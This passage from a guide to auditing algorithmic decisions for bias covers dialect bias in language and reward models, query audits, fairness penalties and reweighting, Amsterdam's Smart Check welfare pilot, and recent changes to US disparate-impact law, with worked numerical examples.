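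A study needs this many pairs because a model may give the same answer to both candidates in most of them. Suppose its decisions differ in 1,000 of the 24,024 pairs, and 560 of those favour the white candidate. The gap in approval rates would be only half a percentage point, but chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split. The estimate would be somewhat less precise than this suggests, because four pairs that share a job posting are not fully independent.

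A language model's output can also depend on how a person writes. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English, which many Black Americans speak, and on Standard American English versions of the same tweets. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers varied whether a model saw the texts separately or side by side, and whether the prompt named the dialect.

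The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap was larger when they compared the two texts side by side, and larger again when the prompt named the dialect. Other versions of one of the models did not consistently show the side-by-side increase when the prompt didn't name the dialect. The researchers then trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated texts separately, but not reliably when it rated them side by side. If an employer uses a language model to rank candidates against one another, a reviewer who tests it on one CV at a time could miss most of the problem.

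Some of the measured gap may not be a reaction to dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises the set of tweets that this and several earlier studies used. Online workers wrote the standard versions, and their instructions led them to change vocabulary and formality as well as dialect. A model that penalised slang regardless of dialect would therefore also produce a gap. A reviewer could check for this by adding a third version of each text in informal Standard American English.

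### Dialect bias in reward models

Part of a language model's objective comes from a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the reward model gives a dialect lower scores, the language model may learn to disfavour that dialect too.

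In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer that people preferred and one they had rejected. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American English using a set of grammar and spelling rules. All 17 models became worse at picking the preferred answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

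All 17 models gave the same answer a higher score in standard English than in African American English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. Every model scored the standard English reply higher even when the prompt was in African American English.

Automatic translation may exaggerate these gaps. Reviewers who spoke the dialect rated text from one of the two translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising awkward writing. On 2,365 human-written pairs of texts, six models preferred the standard version, nine preferred the African American English version, and two had no significant preference. But those texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, unlike the material reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues provide good evidence that dialect can change a reward model's scores, but the direction is less certain.

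Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found similarly mixed results in ten reward models. The models scored correct answers to reasoning problems, with each problem written in both dialects. Eight models' scores differed significantly between dialects, but the direction of the difference varied by topic in all ten. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

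Yang also had the models score single words as answers to a fixed question. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words that appeared only in the standard ones. A reviewer who added up these scores like feature weights to predict a whole text's score could get the direction of the preference wrong. The weight given to dialect depends on the surrounding text, so the reviewer has to test full texts of the kind the system will handle. The reviewer also has to test the finished language model, since later training could strengthen or weaken a preference in the reward model.

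### What a query audit can guarantee

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how many queries an auditor needs to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates when the auditor can submit any applicant. They assume that the auditor knows how features are distributed in each group and what family of models the firm uses, such as formulas that add up weighted features. The auditor doesn't know which model in the family it is, and learns only whether the firm would approve each applicant submitted.

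The simplest approach is to query the algorithm on a random sample from each group and compare the approval rates. The number of queries needed to estimate the gap to within ε grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

An auditor may need far fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves anyone above a certain monthly income, somewhere between £1,000 and £5,000. The auditor first asks about an applicant on £3,000. If the lender approves, the threshold must be £3,000 or less, and the next query is £2,000. After five queries the auditor knows the threshold to within £125, and can use each group's income distribution to calculate the gap in approval rates.

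Yan and Zhang's algorithm follows the same logic for more complicated families. It rules out every model that contradicts an answer, chooses the next query to narrow down what remains, and stops when the largest and smallest possible gaps are no more than 2ε apart. The midpoint is then certain to be within ε of the true gap. Finding the best queries takes too much computation for large families, so Yan and Zhang also designed a randomised version that needs only slightly more queries.

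This approach also protects against a firm that changes its model after the audit. Suppose group A has 2,000 members and the auditor queries 1,000 of them at random. The lender approves 600 of them, so the auditor reports an approval rate of 60%. If the lender's family of models is flexible enough, the lender can later switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 people and refuses everyone else. The group's approval rate is then 30%, although every answer in the audit is still correct.

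Yan and Zhang call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model in the family that gives the same answers to the audit queries. The income audit comes close to this, because the lender could move its threshold by at most £125 without changing an answer. This guarantee can require more queries than measuring the gap once, and it lapses if the firm adopts a model from outside the family or one that answers any of the queries differently. Ordinary monthly retraining could easily produce such a model, even if the firm has no intention to deceive.

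The protection is probably unavailable for language models, because a family flexible enough to include them could contain models that match almost any list of past answers but behave differently on other inputs. The reviewer should record the model version, the full prompt and the date of the test, and repeat the test with new cases whenever the vendor updates the model or the employer edits the prompt.

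## Testing a different objective or different weights

Once a reviewer has traced a gap to a target, a weight or a threshold, they can test whether changing it would narrow the gap and what the trade-offs would be. Most of these tests involve retraining the model, so a reviewer who can only submit queries has to ask the firm to run them.

A fair test changes one thing at a time. The old and new versions both score the same past cases, which should be more recent than the training cases. The reviewer then compares approvals and both kinds of error in each group, including groups that the change was not meant to help. The reviewer also checks the total number of approvals, because a lender that approves almost everyone will have a small gap in approval rates between groups whatever model it uses.

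### Adding the gap to the objective

The most direct remedy is to make the gap part of what the system minimises:

minimise over *w*: loss(*w*) + λ × gap(*w*)

Here the gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. λ, which earlier set the strength of a penalty on large weights, now sets how much the gap counts. When λ is zero, the gap does not affect training.

Suppose a lender tries four values of λ on 10,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and knows who would have repaid. It measures loss as the share of wrong decisions.

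| λ | Accuracy | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 79.5% | 58% | 46% | 12 points |
| 0.25 | 78.0% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Closing the first eight points of the gap lowers accuracy by half a point, which means 50 extra wrong decisions, or about six for each point closed. Each of the next seven points adds 21 wrong decisions, and each of the last five adds 30. λ sets the most extra wrong decisions the builders will accept for each point closed. At λ = 0.1 that limit is ten, so training closes the first eight points and stops there.

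The approval columns show that, in the last row, the lender closes the remaining gap by refusing 250 more people in group A, 200 of whom would have repaid. Group B gains no approvals. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy and the gap would miss this.

A constraint also reduces the gap, but does so by setting a maximum. If the lender requires a gap of five points or less, training picks the third row, however much accuracy that loses. This suits an institution that has promised a particular limit. A penalty is a better fit for one that has decided how much accuracy it will give up.

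The approval gap is hard to use with training methods that improve a model by small steps, because each decision jumps from no to yes at the threshold. Developers often penalise the difference in average scores instead. As the Austrian example showed, two groups can have equal averages and still pass the threshold at very different rates, so the reviewer should measure the approval gap separately after training.

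The price also depends on the target, since an equal split of places in the invented hospital reduced accuracy only when measured by cost.

### Changing the target, the data, a feature or the threshold

To test another target, the reviewer retrains the model on it and judges both versions by the same independent measure, because each version would look best if judged by its own target. Researchers used this method to find that training a hospital model on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients it selected.

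Reweighting means changing the sample weights. Suppose 80 of 100 past borrowers in group A repaid and 60 of 100 in group B. The lender can multiply the cases so that both groups appear to repay at the overall rate of 70%:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 × 0.875 = 70 | 20 × 1.5 = 30 |
| Group B | 60 × 1.167 = 70 | 40 × 0.75 = 30 |

In the reweighted data, group membership does not predict repayment, so a feature that only acts as a proxy for the group no longer helps the model. If group B's lower repayment rate came from missing records, reweighting may make the scores more accurate. If the lower rate is real, the new scores will no longer be calibrated, because they will be too high for group B and too low for group A.

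A reviewer can test a doubtful feature by dropping it, as the ACLU team did with the juvenile probation records in Allegheny County. A milder option is to cap it. In the original three-feature formula, each year at the current address adds 0.02. Someone who earns £1,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived in the same place for 20 years scores 0.85. If the lender counts at most five years, this person scores 0.55 and loses the loan, while the recent mover who scored 0.67 is still refused. The cap narrows the gap between movers and long-term residents but does not raise any mover's score. Retraining with the capped feature might help movers, because the other weights could then adjust.

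Thresholds are the easiest to test because changing them doesn't require retraining the model. If the lender earns £100 on a good loan and loses £300 on a bad one, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 adds borrowers with an expected loss of up to £20 each. The expected loss on a hundred extra loans would therefore be at most £2,000. When the lower threshold applies to everyone, the change in the gap depends on how many people in each group score between 0.70 and 0.75, and the gap can grow.

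### Deleting a protected attribute

Many institutions start by deleting sex or ethnicity from the data. This can leave the gap between groups unchanged, because proxies carry the same information, but it can also make the gap much wider. The next example has two groups of 100 applicants and one feature besides group membership, the length of their credit history in the country.

| | Group A | Chance of repaying | Group B | Chance of repaying |
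|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 80 people | 90% | 30 people | 90% |
| Short history | 20 people | 50% | 70 people | 80% |

Many people in group B are recent immigrants, so a short history is weak evidence of how they handle money. A model that uses group membership refuses only the 20 people in group A with short histories, so it approves 80% of group A and 100% of group B.

Without group membership, the model has to give everyone with a short history the same score. Of these 90 people, 66 (73%) would repay, just below the 75% threshold. The lender refuses them all, and group B's approval rate falls from 100% to 30% while group A's stays at 80%. The lender has turned away 56 people in group B who would have repaid and, by its own figures, lost £1,400 in profit.

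The law may forbid the lender from using ethnicity, even to help group B. If so, the reviewer can suggest a neutral feature that separates the two kinds of short history, such as a credit record from abroad or a year of rent payments, and test whether it restores the approvals.

### Fairness in the prediction or in the decision

Researchers disagree about whether a fairness goal should influence training at all. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that it should not when a well-meaning planner controls both the prediction and the decision. Their planner has a limited number of places and wants to maximise

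Σ *ψ*(g) × (average outcome of people admitted from group g) × (number admitted from group g)

where *ψ*(g) is the weight the planner puts on outcomes in group g. A planner who wants to favour a disadvantaged group gives it a higher weight. The best policy is then to predict each person's outcome as accurately as possible, using every feature including group membership, multiply the prediction by the group's weight, and admit people from the top down. This amounts to a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. The planner's concern for fairness changes the thresholds and leaves the prediction alone.

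Suppose an employer has three jobs, and its model predicts the productivity of three applicants in group A as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, and of three in group B as 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40. If the employer hires the applicants with the highest predictions, all three jobs go to group A. If it gives group B's predictions a weight of 1.2, they become 0.84, 0.78 and 0.48, and the best applicant in group B replaces the third in group A. Total predicted productivity falls from 2.45 to 2.40. Now suppose a fairness penalty had instead made the model ignore the feature that distinguishes the three applicants in group B. To hire one of them, the employer would have to choose at random, with an average productivity of 0.58, and might hire the weakest.

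The result holds even if the recorded target is biased, as long as it contains some information about the real one. In a hiring example from an earlier draft, Rambachan and colleagues suppose that managers' performance reviews are biased against one group. The planner still trains on the reviews and corrects for the bias afterwards.

This seems to contradict Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who found that adding a feature can make a model worse when its target is biased, but the two results assume different knowledge on the part of the decision-maker. In the earlier policing example, a court that knew what share of offenders the police caught in each neighbourhood could divide the predicted chance of arrest by that share and supervise the people most likely to offend. Without those rates, it would do better to leave neighbourhood out.

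Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict, and they name the hospital cost model as a case where people did not agree. Their result is different for private firms, some of which want to discriminate. If a regulator can see the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, it should let firms use any feature that predicts the outcome, and can then make firms with the same prediction function follow the same rule. If the regulator cannot see these, the best policy in their model resembles existing law, with limits on disparate treatment and tests for disparate impact. This part of the model also assumes that people with the same features have the same average outcome in both groups.

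Work on less discriminatory alternatives, by Emily Black, Talia Gillis, Benjamin Laufer and others, starts from the Rashomon effect described earlier. If one of several equally accurate models has a much smaller gap between groups, a firm has little reason to use another. The developers use group membership only to compare the models, so every applicant still faces the same formula and threshold. The approach makes sense when the law forbids separate thresholds, or when a reviewer can influence which model a firm uses but not how the firm makes decisions.

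This kind of search needs a tolerance that the reviewer sets in advance, such as half a point of accuracy. At that tolerance, the second row in the table of λ values would qualify and the third would not. The developers then train many candidates, varying the features, settings and random starting points, and pick the one within the tolerance that has the smallest gap.

The winning model's small measured gap may be due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the developers test each on 500 people from each group. With approval rates around 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would appear to have a gap of only about 2 points. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the reviewer should measure the winning model's gap again on cases not used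 in the search.

There is a strong case for a public body to use an accurate prediction and an openly chosen threshold if it runs its own system, knows roughly how biased its target is and may lawfully set thresholds by group. Outsiders can also see and criticise that choice more easily than a penalty applied during training. Few private lenders or employers meet those conditions, and for them a search among similar models is the more realistic test.

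### Smart Check: a correction that failed in live use

Amsterdam tried one of these remedies on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

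Amsterdam's model was trained to predict whether a welfare application was "investigation worthy", a label the city took from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also tried to avoid proxies for these, such as postcodes.

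The city's fairness criterion was the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
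| Share of flagged applicants who were not worth investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The second figure is higher because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones, so a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged. The disparity is reversed in the last row, where flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes.

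The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving out the protected attributes had not prevented these disparities. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

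The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the rest. This removed most of the gap by nationality on the same past applications. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city had not checked, between parents and other applicants.

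The city had some warning that the correction might not last. Its Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, had called in March 2022 for the project to stop. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), describes an earlier study at the city in which a researcher named Goedhart concluded that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that the trade-off with accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

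A live pilot in the summer of 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The City of Amsterdam had said in the Dutch algorithm register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the right ones. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

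The failure arose partly because more than half the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose that 10% of actual applications deserved investigation and that they were otherwise similar to the training cases. A model trained on an even split would then give a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, to someone whose true chance of deserving investigation was about 12%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

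The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A difference that large would arise about one time in six even if the model had no real bias. Detecting it reliably would take around 3,200 people of each sex. The audit of the Austrian young-adult formula had the same problem, since it narrowed the formula's gap on a test sample of about 200.

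So the pilot does not prove that Smart Check discriminated against women. The earlier tests showed that the reweighted model would have treated one set of past applicants more evenly, which did not prove that it was fair. Before relying on such a fix, a reviewer should ask for a trial in which the model scores new applications without affecting anyone, runs long enough to measure each group, and has a stopping rule written in advance. Caseworkers should screen the same applications for comparison. The two published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers did this in the pilot.

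Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions it knew to be biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought no reweighting could fix the idea, because a model that looks fair by nationality may still treat migrant women unfairly. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts likewise argues for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". Berkers's point is a reason to compare any remedy with the process it would replace, and De Zwart's is a reason to check combinations of groups.

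### Disparate impact in American law

A better alternative can also be evidence in court. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps of an American employment case. The person suing shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical gap, and the employer replies that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

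Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told them to eliminate it as far as possible (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*). The Justice Department removed it from its rules on recipients of federal money in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). In January 2026, the housing department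 had also proposed removing its rules (HUD, 2026).

The most important change for credit models came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that a rule issued on 22 April 2026, and in effect from 21 July, removed the "effects test" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which removes one way of treating a disadvantaged group differently. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the congressional watchdog, says the CFPB expected lower compliance costs for lenders and accepted that some consumers might face greater barriers to credit.

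Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second such case.

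In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they push employers towards race-based decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Knappenberger writes that, under the opinion, any alternative would also have to be equally effective for the employer. The second row of the λ table might fail that standard because it lowers accuracy by half a point, but a model with a smaller gap and the same accuracy could pass.

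Some states' laws are moving the other way. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable, and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Massachusetts had already used its own powers in the Earnest settlement. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

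For now, an American lender faces little federal pressure to look for a less discriminatory model, but it may face a claim under state law, and the federal position could change again if the lawsuits succeed. A lender that keeps its test results will be better prepared for either. The reviewer should also note exactly how the lender used group membership, because comparing finished models by group is legally safer than setting separate thresholds for each group, though opponents of disparate-impact rules object to both.

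### Recording a finding

A finding should be specific enough that someone else could repeat the test and disagree with the decision. The entries below describe the lender from the λ table.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Clause or weight at issue | The objective counts wrong decisions and gives no weight to the approval gap (λ = 0) |
| Goal it conflicts with | Statistical parity, which the lending policy names as its criterion |
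| Size of the effect | Approval rates of 60% and 40%; gap of 20 points, 95% confidence interval 18 to 22, from 5,000 past applicants in each group |
| Alternatives tested | λ of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, with gaps of 12, 5 and 0 points and 50, 200 and 350 extra wrong decisions |
| Decision, and who made it | The lending committee chose 0.1 on 3 March |
| Reasons | The committee would accept up to ten extra wrong decisions for each point; the compliance officer preferred 0.25 and put her reasons in writing |
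| Triggers for a new review | A gap above 15 points for two quarters running; any change to the target, features, threshold or λ; a new source of applicants; a relevant court ruling |

The reviewer should record the alternatives that failed as well as the one the institution chose, so that nobody can later claim there was no other option. The names of the people who made the choice matter because choosing between 50 and 200 extra wrong decisions is a policy decision. In Amsterdam, city council members learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work.

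A trigger for a new review needs a named person who must act on it and a number, date or event that sets it off. "Monitor regularly" specifies none of these. The first new review should come soon after launch, once the lender has enough live decisions to check whether the 12-point gap measured on past applicants has held.
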